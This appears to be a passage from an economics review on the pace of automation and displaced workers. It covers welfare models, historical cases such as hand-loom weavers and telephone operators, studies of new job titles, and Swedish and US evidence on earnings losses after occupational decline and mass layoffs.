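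The welfare threshold barely changes under several other assumptions, including a different formula for the queue. It is more sensitive to the amount of automation. If machines eventually take over 25 percent of work instead of 35, the threshold falls from 7.2 to 3.8 percent, and if they take over 45 percent, it rises to 9.9 percent. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the figure of 26 percent. If retraining capacity is limited and people can give up, concentrating layoffs lengthens the queue and makes leaving more attractive, but economists have not yet measured the quantities that determine how many people leave.

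### Workers who cannot borrow

Rapid automation can do harm even without a queue for retraining. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers whose pay falls when machines enter their occupation and partly recovers as they move to another. These workers want to borrow against their later income, but lenders are reluctant to lend to someone between jobs. A dollar is therefore worth much more to them early in the transition than later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate.

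Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the automation of routine work in the United States since 1980. Workers who change occupation may spend a few months without a job and permanently lose 18 percent of their productivity, because some of their skills do not carry over. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. At the best pace in the model, this takes 22 years, and the government slows automation to that pace with a temporary tax on investment in it. Beraja and Zorzi chose a measure of social welfare that excludes any gain from redistribution itself. Slowing automation raises welfare in the model by giving workers more income when they most need it.

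The gains and losses, expressed as permanent changes in consumption, are modest:

| Group | Effect of slower automation |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| People who start work later | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

Paying displaced workers directly could help them as much, but it would cost about $19,000 per worker in an automated occupation, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a 2022 version of the study, Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4 percent, twenty times the published figure.

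### Workers who move slowly

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses similar evidence on routine jobs and focuses on how slowly people leave a declining occupation. Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16 percent slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers in other jobs. The paper's model reproduces this gap when only 2.7 percent of workers leave disrupted jobs each year. At that rate, half of them would still be in those jobs after about 26 years if nobody retired.

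This is compatible with the average wait of nine and a half months in Levy Yeyati's model because the two rates measure different things. Levy Yeyati's rate is based on people who finished a training course and had a job some months later. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a worker counts as having moved only after reaching an occupation where automation has not lowered pay, so someone can find work within a year and still spend decades on lower pay. Levy Yeyati allows for part of this loss by assuming that re-employed workers earn less than before, about 26 percent less in the oldest group.

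In Lehr and Restrepo's model, automation lowers the lifetime welfare of workers in disrupted jobs by 1 to 3 percent and raises that of other workers by 8 percent. A temporary tax on automation, starting at about 7.5 to 10 percent and then falling, would turn the losses into small gains. The tax is justified only if the government cannot identify the workers harmed by automation and pay them directly.

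In both of these models, people leave the labour force permanently only at the end of their working lives. The models support the claim that displaced workers can lose from rapid change while others gain, but they provide no evidence that such change permanently excludes people from work. Both also draw on the decline of routine jobs over several decades, and AI could displace people faster.

### Firms that lose each other's customers

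Displaced workers also spend less, which can hurt firms other than their former employer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that this can lead firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI system does the same task for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage through a new job or public support, and so loses $70. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry's sales fall by $35. With ten equal firms in the industry, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the rest. It therefore gains $66.50, while the ten firms together gain $35.

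Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop when the added cost uses up the gain they see. The share of tasks that they automate beyond the level best for all of them together is:

**excess automation = lost sales per task × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k**

N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. With the figures above and a very large number of firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximise its total profit. A monopolist would avoid the problem because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Knowing about the danger doesn't help competing firms, since one that holds back still loses customers when its rivals automate.

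In this model, retraining matters for firms as well as workers. The more of their old pay displaced workers recover, the less firms lose in sales, and if workers recover all of it, the excess automation disappears. If they end up in better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because part of the extra spending goes to their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, since displaced workers have usually had lasting earnings losses.

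Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model one industry in one period, and in their main version the owners spend none of their profits in that industry. They also leave out the central bank. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes one in a model of the whole economy, where automation also moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. If policy does not react, demand falls and the economy enters a slump. But if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Its ability to do this is limited, because inflation may rise in the early years and interest rates may later reach zero. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and the vulnerability that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe may never become visible if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

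### The cost of delay

Slower adoption would also delay cheaper goods and higher incomes. In Levy Yeyati's model, choosing the slow path over the fast one means losing the equivalent of about six years of the full productivity gain, before discounting. If the gain is 9.4 percent, the loss is more than half of one year's output. The whole population would bear it, including people poorer than the displaced workers.

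ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from a US think tank that favours rapid innovation, argues for judging technology by its effect on society rather than on a single firm or worker. In the models of Levy Yeyati and of Beraja and Zorzi, which already add up gains and losses across society, some transitions are still too fast. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the gains and how well displaced workers adjust.

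Lehr and Restrepo provide the strongest evidence against slowing technology itself. In their model, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower if the technology behind routine automation had advanced at half the pace, even with no tax on automation. This is consistent with their support for a temporary tax. A small tax mainly discourages barely profitable uses of a machine, so little output is lost, and it raises money that the government can give back to people. Slower invention makes every use of the machine more expensive without raising any money for the government to give back.

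Expanding adjustment capacity would avoid the cost of delay. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling it reduces the break-even gain for welfare from 7.2 to 3.4 percent and the cost that a worker displaced at the peak imposes on others from 1.29 to 0.31 years of earnings. These figures exclude the cost of the extra capacity. If capacity instead starts at its original level and grows by 5 percent a year, the break-even gain falls only to 6.5 percent. Such growth adds only about a quarter to capacity by the time the fast transition is 90 percent complete, so most of the places would have to exist before the layoffs begin.

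## Historical records of occupations that disappeared and appeared

In the models, the lasting harm from automation depends on its pace and on how many displaced workers move into other jobs. Historical records offer evidence on both, though only for a few occupations. The pay of British hand-loom weavers collapsed decades before the last of them stopped work. Machines replaced American telephone operators one city at a time, and each changeover took minutes. Lift operators disappeared over most of a century. Dockworkers on the US West Coast bargained for a share of the savings from machinery.

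### Hand-loom weavers

Mechanisation at first made weavers better off. Machines began to spin yarn cheaply in the late 18th century, but weaving still required a person at a loom, so demand for weavers rose sharply. History of Information, a reference website, puts their number in the United Kingdom at 400,000 during the boom of 1795 to 1805.

Power looms then took over weaving too. By the usual estimates, the number of cotton hand-loom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly earnings had already dropped by well over half between 1805 and 1830, while their number was still rising or holding steady.

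Low pay also kept hand looms in use. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes Scottish weavers whose wages were so low that machinery was unprofitable. In Leontief's example, smaller rations similarly delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. The Scottish weavers also faced competition from Irish immigrants, and in bad times their work almost stopped.

In 1827, a parliamentary committee saw little hope that a revival of trade would bring back the handloom weavers' work, and it reported that other trades were too full to take them (extract published as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, 2017). Local taxpayers funded poor relief, so the weavers' distress spread to their neighbours. In many places the relief funds were nearly exhausted, and the poorest taxpayers had come to depend on relief themselves.

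Some parishes topped up weavers' wages. Weavers worked by the piece, so officials could calculate what a diligent man would earn in a week and base his allowance on that amount. A man who worked less lost income. *The Industrial Revolution* attributes weavers' growing reliance on these allowances to the power loom. Oldham, a cotton town, had not used them in 1824. According to an official report of 1834, the system drove weavers to work beyond their strength.

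Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records that John Maxwell told the House of Commons in 1835 that the question of the hand-loom weavers involved the interests, and almost the existence, of a million people. In a debate of December 1837, also in Hansard, another member called for a minimum wage or lower taxes on necessities. A royal commission set up that year finished in 1841 with a report by the economist Nassau Senior. The report rejected attempts to fix wages by law and recommended cheaper imported food and better schooling. It in effect advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

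In June 1842 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, told the Commons that accounts of severe distress among weavers around Burnley were on the whole not exaggerated. According to Hansard, he said the government had sent an official to investigate, along with some money from a charitable subscription, but had given none of its own money for poor relief.

*The Industrial Revolution* defends the refusal to intervene on the grounds that hand-loom weaving was already doomed. That is a good argument against subsidising hand-woven cloth, but not against helping weavers into other work, since people whose occupation has no future are the ones who most need a new one.

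The weavers' children had better prospects, because the factories were growing and hired many young people. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that by 1840 ventilation and sanitation in factories compared well with those in weavers' cottages, and factory work had lost much of its stigma. These sources do not follow individual families, so they cannot establish how many of the children took factory jobs.

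Machines did not cause all of the weavers' poverty. In an 1840 account of Coventry's ribbon weavers, Fletcher quotes the mayor, who remembered that in his youth the whole trade lived on charity, poor relief and credit for at least two months a year.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most were young, white and American-born, and turnover reached 40 percent a year. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began replacing operators with dial telephones in the late 1910s. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the different dates at which cities switched to dialling to measure what happened to the operators and to the young women who came after them.

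A city's switch to dial telephone service took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to carry out. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not, and found that switching immediately cut the number of young operators by 50 to 80 percent.

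Nationally, the change was slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s. Dialling reached 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930, 60 percent by 1940 and all of them only in 1978. The expansion of the network raised the number of operators in the telephone industry from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, and there were still 153,000 in 1940. An operator in the 1920s could therefore lose her job overnight while the total number of operators was growing.

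Many of these women married and changed their names between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced them using family trees that genealogists had built online. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a switch. The table gives the effect of a switch ten years after the first census, in percentage points. "Uncertain" marks results that chance could plausibly explain.

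| Age at first census | Still an operator | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | −5.0 | −2.8 (uncertain) | +6.2 (uncertain) |
| 21 to 25 | −8.3 | −3.2 (uncertain) | +18.6 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 | +6.1 (uncertain) |
| All ages | −8.1 | −3.6 | +10.1 |

Among women over 25, a switch pushed about 12 in 100 out of their occupation and 7 or 8 in 100 out of work altogether. A switch could only harm operators who would have stayed, and many would have left within ten years anyway, so these figures may look small for the near-elimination of a job. Operators who were still working ended up in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected. The census did not record wages until 1940, so this estimate relies on the usual pay in each occupation and understates the loss for anyone who earned less than that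 in her new one.

A 1933 government survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross also discuss, describes the first year after displacement in more detail. Of 78 operators displaced in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or at private switchboards. Together they make up 65 percent, almost the same share as among displaced Americans in 2026. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the displaced operators.

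Young women who reached working age after a switch did better. Their employment rate barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. However, the margin of error runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, so the estimate does not rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

The evidence on where they worked is stronger. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8, in secretarial and typing work by 0.5, and in beauty parlours by 0.1. The secretarial jobs paid about as well as switchboard work, but the restaurant jobs paid less and went mainly to the youngest. On average, the new mix of occupations paid 1 percent less, or 2 percent less for women aged 16 to 20.

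Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired, which is the reinstatement effect of the task model. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Higher productivity does not explain the new jobs, because telephone charges typically went up after a switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year.

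Employment of young women did fall after a switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also coped less well. The women in the study also had an unusual advantage because office work was expanding and open to them. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and the results may not hold for groups that employers kept out of offices.

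### Lift operators

The lift operator is the standard example of an occupation that automation destroyed, largely because other examples are hard to find. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) studied detailed occupations and found that those that used computers grew faster. The paper is better known for its finding, reported in Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010 for reasons that Bessen could "largely" attribute to automation.

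The United States had roughly 100,000 lift operators around 1950. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, the automatic lift dates from 1900, but Americans took five decades to become comfortable with it. Building owners could then convert one lift at a time. This suggests that the occupation declined slowly, but without records of the operators themselves, it doesn't show that the decline was painless for them.

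The count also uses a very strict definition of elimination. Telephone operators were in the 1950 list, but they do not count as eliminated because a few remained in 2010, even though machines had taken over nearly all of their work. The count also depends on why an occupation disappeared. Bessen attributes the loss of 32 other occupations to falling demand and five, including telegraph operator, to technological obsolescence. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boarding-house keeper as an example of the first group. The count therefore leaves out telegraph operators who lost their jobs to the telephone, although they were no less displaced than lift operators replaced by push buttons.

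Over sixty years, 38 occupations disappeared, or about one in seven. Some may have disappeared only from the records, because the Census Bureau changed its classification of occupations with every census. Only one disappearance was attributed to automation, which supports the view that automation rarely removes every job in an occupation. But that count is weak evidence of how many people lose their jobs while their occupation survives.

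### West Coast dockworkers

Dockworkers on the US West Coast had bargaining power because their union's rules limited the size of loads and set the number of men in each gang. Employers could save little labour with new equipment unless the union agreed. In October 1960 the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It allowed employers to change how they handled cargo. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of machinery, and paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years.

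A dockworker with 25 years of service could retire at 65 with $7,920 from the fund, or leave at 62 and draw the same sum as $220 a month for three years. The fund would also guarantee registered men the equivalent of 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced the available work. Employers never had to pay this guarantee under the first agreement, because cargo volumes grew. The 1966 renewal dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement payment. The agreement is therefore useful evidence on early retirement, but not on how a wage guarantee would work in a collapsing occupation.

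The guarantee did not cover partly registered and casual workers, who took shifts that registered men left over, or young people who might otherwise have become dockworkers. This shifted much of the risk to people who were not yet fully in the occupation, whereas among telephone operators, the people already in the job bore most of the loss. The agreement did not permanently settle disputes over container work, which helped to cause a strike in 1971 that lasted more than four months.

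Weavers could not have struck a similar deal. They worked at home, in a trade that newcomers could easily enter, and had no rules that an employer would pay to remove. Workers can bargain for support only if they can delay the technology, and many of those who most need help cannot.

### New job titles since 1940

Occupations also appear, and the evidence for this covers many cases. The US Census Bureau uses an index of about 30,000 job titles to classify the answers people write on census forms, and adds a title when enough people report it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and treated each genuine addition as new work. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

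These examples suggest that most new work is a new speciality within an older trade. The index can also lag far behind events. Orville and Wilbur Wright each listed their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and inventor of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

*New Frontiers* estimates that a majority of current American employment is in specialities that have appeared since 1940. But the index lists titles and does not count the people who hold them, so researchers assumed that if 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, 5 percent of its workers did new work. In the later study of who does new work, Autor and colleagues checked this assumption against people's own job descriptions and found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. The older method gives about one in three. The gap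 is probably smaller for titles dating from the 1940s, which have had longer to attract workers, and the new method is deliberately cautious. Even so, "a majority" now looks like an upper estimate.

From 1940 to 1980, much new work appeared in production and clerical occupations with middling pay. Since 1980, most has appeared in highly paid professions, and a smaller part in low-paid services. Displaced clerks in the 1950s could often find new work at a similar level of skill and pay, but today they are more likely to have to choose between a profession that requires a degree and a service job that pays less.

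Autor and colleagues also tested whether technology that extends work (augmentation) has different effects from technology that replaces it (automation). They analysed the text of all US utility patents issued between 1920 and 2018. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, which describe what workers provide. They counted it as automating the occupation if it resembled the tasks listed in an official dictionary of occupations, which describe what workers do. A patent could do both or neither. By this measure, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails augments beauticians' work, while a 1976 machine for processing mail automates mail handlers' work.

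New job titles appeared where augmentation was strong, but automation did not predict where they appeared. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The same occupations often received both kinds of patent, so differences in overall exposure to technology are unlikely to explain these results. To test whether the relationships were causal, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the results held.

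Most important for displaced workers, automation does not create new work in the occupation it shrinks, so any new work there comes from another source, such as augmentation or stronger demand. The study also suggests that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while augmentation's benefit to employment has not grown. Autor and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because a count of similar patents only roughly measures a technology's importance.

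Demand also affects where new work appears. Fewer new job titles appeared in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, and more appeared in occupations where changes in the population's age structure raised demand. These demographic changes help explain the new jobs in personal services. Technology has augmented these jobs relatively little, but they have been an important source of new work for people without a degree.

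### Who does new work

Education makes the most consistent difference to who does new work. Autor and colleagues found that in 2011–2023, across all occupations, people with an advanced degree were 4.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than people who had only finished high school. Among workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was 2.9 points. Both gaps are substantial relative to the average likelihood of 18.3 percent.

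Age matters much less than the main finding about younger workers suggests. The table shows how much the likelihood of doing new work differs, in percentage points, between otherwise similar people.

| Comparison, 2011–2023 | Across all occupations | Within the same occupation, industry and county |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 30–54, against 16–29 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| Ages 55–64, against 16–29 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
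| Urban, against rural | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Advanced degree, against high school | +4.9 | +2.9 |

Across the whole economy, older workers are slightly more likely than young people to hold new titles. Young people are more likely to hold them only within detailed occupations, and by less than one point. This does not establish that a 55-year-old can easily move into new work, because the figures don't show who entered these jobs recently. A programmer who took up a title introduced in 1980 and has held it ever since still counts as doing new work.

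Rural workers are only modestly less likely than urban workers to do new work, and most of the gap reflects their occupations, industries and counties. A displaced worker in a small town may still live far from the nearest job of this kind.

Better evidence on movement comes from 1.8 million people whom Autor and colleagues traced between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of those in established work in 1940, 7.2 percent were doing new work in 1950. Of those already in new work in 1940, 19.0 percent were doing new work in 1950, often under a still newer title. But so many more people started in established work that, by these figures, they held about 94 percent of the group's new-work jobs in 1950.

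That result suggests that people with old jobs can move into new work, but it covers only people who were working in both years, so it leaves out young people who started work in the 1940s and anyone who had stopped working by 1950. It also does not identify who had lost a job, and the war made demand for labour unusually high during part of the decade.

The war also provides a test of whether governments can create new work. The US government financed large wartime manufacturing plants, each worth at least $10 million, in some counties and not in others. There was no difference between these counties in the share of workers doing new work in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants. Local workers shared in the new jobs, since people who had already worked in those counties before the war were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new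 work than similar people elsewhere, against an average of 5.7 percent. The effect was small, and nearly all of it came in work linked to new technology.

Workers who enter a new occupation late gain less from it. Job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid about 5 percent more than comparable established work, those from 1980 to 2000 paid 1.6 percent more, and those from the 1970s paid slightly less. Autor and colleagues think the premium fades as more people acquire the skills, although they cannot rule out that demand for older skills has fallen. Either way, a displaced worker who needs several years to retrain may reach a new occupation after much of its premium has gone.

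### Do new roles arise only in aggregate?

People who say that new roles arise "only in aggregate" accept that the economy creates enough new work but object that displaced workers do not share in it.

The concession is mostly right for the United States since 1940, but it does not always hold. Augmentation and rising demand created new job titles in every period, and young women found other jobs after the telephone switchboards closed. That adjustment failed in cities where the Depression had sharply reduced demand. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found in 1827, half a century into the Industrial Revolution, that other trades were too full to absorb the weavers. Overall recovery seems to depend on general prosperity as well as technology, and it can come too late to help displaced workers.

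Most of the 78 operators in the 1933 survey had found work within a year. In the linked census records, fewer than one in ten older operators left work altogether because of a switch to dialling. Many people with established jobs in 1940 had moved into new work by 1950. The accusation is therefore too strong as it stands, but the records do show that operators who lost their jobs, particularly older ones, suffered losses that the next generation largely escaped. New work now also requires more education than many displaced workers have.

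Former operators also became shop assistants, clerks and waitresses, occupations that existed long before the dial telephone. Counting new job titles therefore exaggerates how hard it is to find work again. It also misses the loss of pay, since some of these jobs paid less. Of these groups, the weavers came closest to being shut out of work as a group, but even they suffered mostly from very low pay while still working.

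### What the records leave out

Economic historians have only a few cases to work with. People remember weavers and telephone operators because their losses were large and visible, so those losses may have been worse than average. But good records may also have survived mainly for occupations with large employers, strong unions or a sympathetic parliament, and workers elsewhere may have fared worse. Four cases are too few to show which bias is larger.

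Most of the declines were also slow, at least nationally. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that telephone operators in any one city lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today would, which makes their case a demanding test of how well a local economy can adapt. But automation removed only about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a city, and employers in other industries could hire the women who would have become operators. If AI reduced demand for many office occupations within the same few years, it could also shrink the occupations that once took in displaced workers.

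The greatest weakness of these records is that they tend to miss people who stop working. A census takes place every ten years, so a woman who lost her job in 1931, spent five years unemployed and became a waitress in 1936 looks the same in 1940 as one who changed jobs in a week. The 1940 and 1950 records of new work cover only people with jobs at both dates. Even in the telephone study, which counts people out of work, Feigenbaum and Gross found only about a third of the operators from 1920 in online family trees, and only half of those in the next census. They gave more weight to the kinds of women they found least often, but weighting cannot correct for differences the census did not record.

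Reasons for leaving are equally hard to recover. A former operator at home with children in 1930 might have chosen to be there or might have given up looking for work, and the census would have recorded her the same way in either case. The weavers' records have the opposite problem, since poor relief records show those who became destitute but not those who found other work. Countries with population registers can now follow almost everyone's earnings and benefits from year to year, so studies of recent occupational decline are much more likely to find the people who dropped out.

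## Career records of workers whose occupations declined

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish registers to follow workers from 1986 to 2013. People whose occupation shrank earned on average 2 to 5 percent less over those 28 years than similar people whose occupation did not. Among the lowest earners in each occupation, the loss was 8 to 11 percent. American studies of mass layoffs find losses of 20 percent or more that last for years. The results are compatible, because an occupation can shrink while most of its workers stay employed, whereas mass-layoff studies measure the losses of people who left a firm in trouble.

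### How the Swedish study identified unexpected decline

Edin and colleagues used American figures to decide which Swedish occupations had declined. The figures came from the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics careers guide that gives the number of jobs in hundreds of occupations. Swedish statistics from the 1990s onwards use broad categories, whereas the American ones separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The researchers classed an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016, and matched the American occupations to about 1,100 Swedish ones. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that would later decline, such as typist, office telephone operator, machine fitter or seamstress.

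People who expect an occupation to decline may stay out of it, so the effect of decline on workers' careers is best measured where few people foresaw it. The 1986–87 handbook also forecast employment in each occupation, on a five-step scale from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". Edin and colleagues compared occupations that later shrank with others that had the same forecast and similar past growth. This comparison excludes much of the decline that a well-informed worker could have predicted in 1985.

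Workers in declining occupations also had to be comparable to other workers. The main sample consists of 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, old enough to have settled on an occupation and too young to reach retirement age by 2013. Men in the declining occupations had scored lower on the Swedish military's tests of reasoning and of traits such as coping with stress, but this difference almost disappeared among men of the same age, education, county and earnings.

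The table gives results from two comparisons. The broad comparison matches people by gender, age, education, county and earnings in 1985. The close comparison also accounts for the employment forecast, the industry and the general type of occupation, so it mostly compares typists with other office workers.

| Effect of being in a declining occupation in 1985 | Broad comparison | Close comparison |
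|---|---|---|
| Size of the occupation by 2013, relative to others | About a third smaller | About a fifth smaller |
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | −5% | −2% |
| Time in work, 1986–2013 | −6 months | −2 months |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation in 2013 | −11 points | −4.5 points |

A loss of 5 percent came to about 350,000 kronor in 2014 prices, slightly more than the average Swedish worker earned in 2013. Real wages in Sweden rose throughout this period for every age, gender and education group. Many people in declining occupations therefore probably lost earnings because their pay grew more slowly, rather than because it fell.

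People in the sample worked for about 23 of the 28 years on average, so a loss of two to six months is far from permanent exclusion. Unemployment accounts for roughly a third of the lost time and state-run retraining for just under a tenth. Lost time explains only part of the lost earnings. In the broad comparison, people lost 2 percent of their working time but 5 percent of their earnings, which suggests that about three of the five points came from earning less while in work. In the close comparison, lost time and lower earnings while in work each account for about half of the loss.

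The losses built up slowly. In the close comparison, none appeared in the first five to ten years, and in both comparisons yearly losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Technology was a likely cause of decline for more than half of the affected workers, and their losses were similar to those of the rest. Edin and colleagues also identified occupations in which a technology could do all or nearly all of the tasks, whether or not employment later fell. People who started in these occupations lost 5 to 7 percent of their earnings. Using an automated web search to identify such occupations gave a less precise estimate of 1 to 3 percent.

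Edin and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on the average loss, because the workers in other occupations used for comparison probably gained from new technology. But the figures could also understate the loss. Typists who become filing clerks, for example, may push down filing clerks' pay, which would make the typists' own loss look smaller. When Edin and colleagues left out the categories that mixed declining and other occupations, the loss rose only slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

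### The lowest earners in each occupation

The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation fared much worse than average. They lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of employment. Between 1992 and 2013 they spent about 63 more days registered as unemployed than similar low earners in other occupations, a fifth more. By the most cautious estimate, unemployment and state retraining account for only 22 percent of their lost employment. They may have spent the rest looking for work without benefits, taking private courses or outside the labour force, but the data do not distinguish between these. The lost employment is the strongest sign of exclusion in the Swedish evidence, though it amounts to about 6 percent of a low earner's working time.

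A simple economic model predicts the opposite pattern. Suppose that demand for typists falls and they can become cashiers at no cost. The best typists earn far more than the worst, but few of them would be equally outstanding cashiers, while the worst typists might be no worse than the others at the till. The best typists therefore have the most to lose.

Edin and colleagues explain their result by assuming that changing occupation is costly, but less so for people who will do well in the new occupation, because they find a job there sooner. Under these assumptions, good typists who would also make good cashiers move early and lose little, while weak typists tend to stay until they lose their jobs and then face a long search. In the data, the lowest and highest earners were both more likely to leave a declining occupation than those in the middle, although the estimate for the highest earners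 is imprecise. This pattern fits the explanation, in which high earners leave by choice and low earners leave because they have lost their jobs.

### Losses after mass layoffs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the best-known study of mass layoffs, found that experienced workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 percent of their annual earnings in the long run. According to *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, the data covered Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986 and workers who had been with their employer for six years at the start. The 1993 study also found that earnings began to fall before workers left, and that losses were substantial even for those who found jobs in similar firms. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that workers had lost something valuable in their relationship with the employer, but could not identify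 what it was.

Later studies in other places and periods give similar figures. Moore and Scott-Clayton, in *The Firms Role in Displaced Workers Earnings Losses*, estimate that workers displaced in Ohio in the mid-2000s were earning 22 percent less after four years. The US research organisation Equitable Growth (2021) describes a study of men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. These men initially earned 30 percent less than men who stayed with the same firms, and 15 to 20 years later they still earned 20 percent less than workers who had kept their jobs.

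Some employers pay more than others for the same kind of worker, and people who lose a job at a higher-paying employer rarely find another like it. Moore and Scott-Clayton attribute 24 percent of the long-run loss to this. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) puts the share at 17 percent for workers displaced in Washington State during the recession that began in 2007. Washington's records include hours as well as earnings, and they show that the losses came mainly from lower hourly pay rather than shorter hours.

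### Why slow decline costs less

The gap between 2 to 5 percent and 20 percent or more is partly due to differences between countries, since Edin and colleagues cite losses of only 4 to 6 percent of annual earnings after mass layoffs in Sweden. The studies also average over different groups of people. The Swedish study of decline includes everyone who held the occupation in 1985, whether or not they ever lost a job. If 15 out of 100 typists lose their jobs and earn 25 percent less from then on, while the other 85 lose nothing, the average loss across all 100 is just under 4 percent. The average loss in a declining occupation can therefore be small even when workers who are dismissed lose much more.

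Slow decline also leads to fewer dismissals, because employers can rely on retirement and normal turnover. In the Swedish sample, only 29 percent of workers were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, equivalent to about 4.3 percent leaving each year. If an occupation with 100 workers stopped hiring and people left at that rate, about 80 would remain after five years and 64 after ten. To halve the occupation in five years, employers would have to dismiss about 30 people. This rough calculation probably overstates how much employers can achieve without dismissals, since some workers who left their occupation had lost their jobs. But it also leaves out retirement, because everyone in the sample was young at the start.

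A gradual decline also avoids the shock that a plant closure causes in the local economy. Edin and colleagues warn that machine learning could replace occupations faster while also reducing job opportunities generally. In the period they studied, the most skilled occupations largely avoided decline. Professionals who have invested heavily in skills for one occupation might lose more if AI reduces demand for their work.

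Bana studied American workers who had lost their jobs and found a clear pattern: they fared worse afterwards when demand for their occupation was falling. This matters for AI because someone who loses a job when an insurer goes bankrupt can normally apply to other insurers, but not if those insurers have all automated the same job.

### Why some displaced workers lose little

Earnings losses after mass layoffs also vary widely around the average. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that American workers who spent little or no time without a job lost no earnings on average. Those out of work for a long time had large, lasting losses, and people who had been jobless tended to move to lower-paying firms.

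Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, that a minority with catastrophic losses heavily influenced the average loss among workers whose firms closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. In the full study, *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), losses differed widely even between people of the same age, gender and education who had worked for the same firm. Those who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region, while those who lost most eventually made about as many changes, but later.

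This does not establish that delay causes the loss, because employers may quickly hire people with strengths that no register records, and those people might have done well after a longer wait too. But if waiting causes much of the loss, a longer queue for new jobs would harm more displaced workers, as happens in Levy Yeyati's model.

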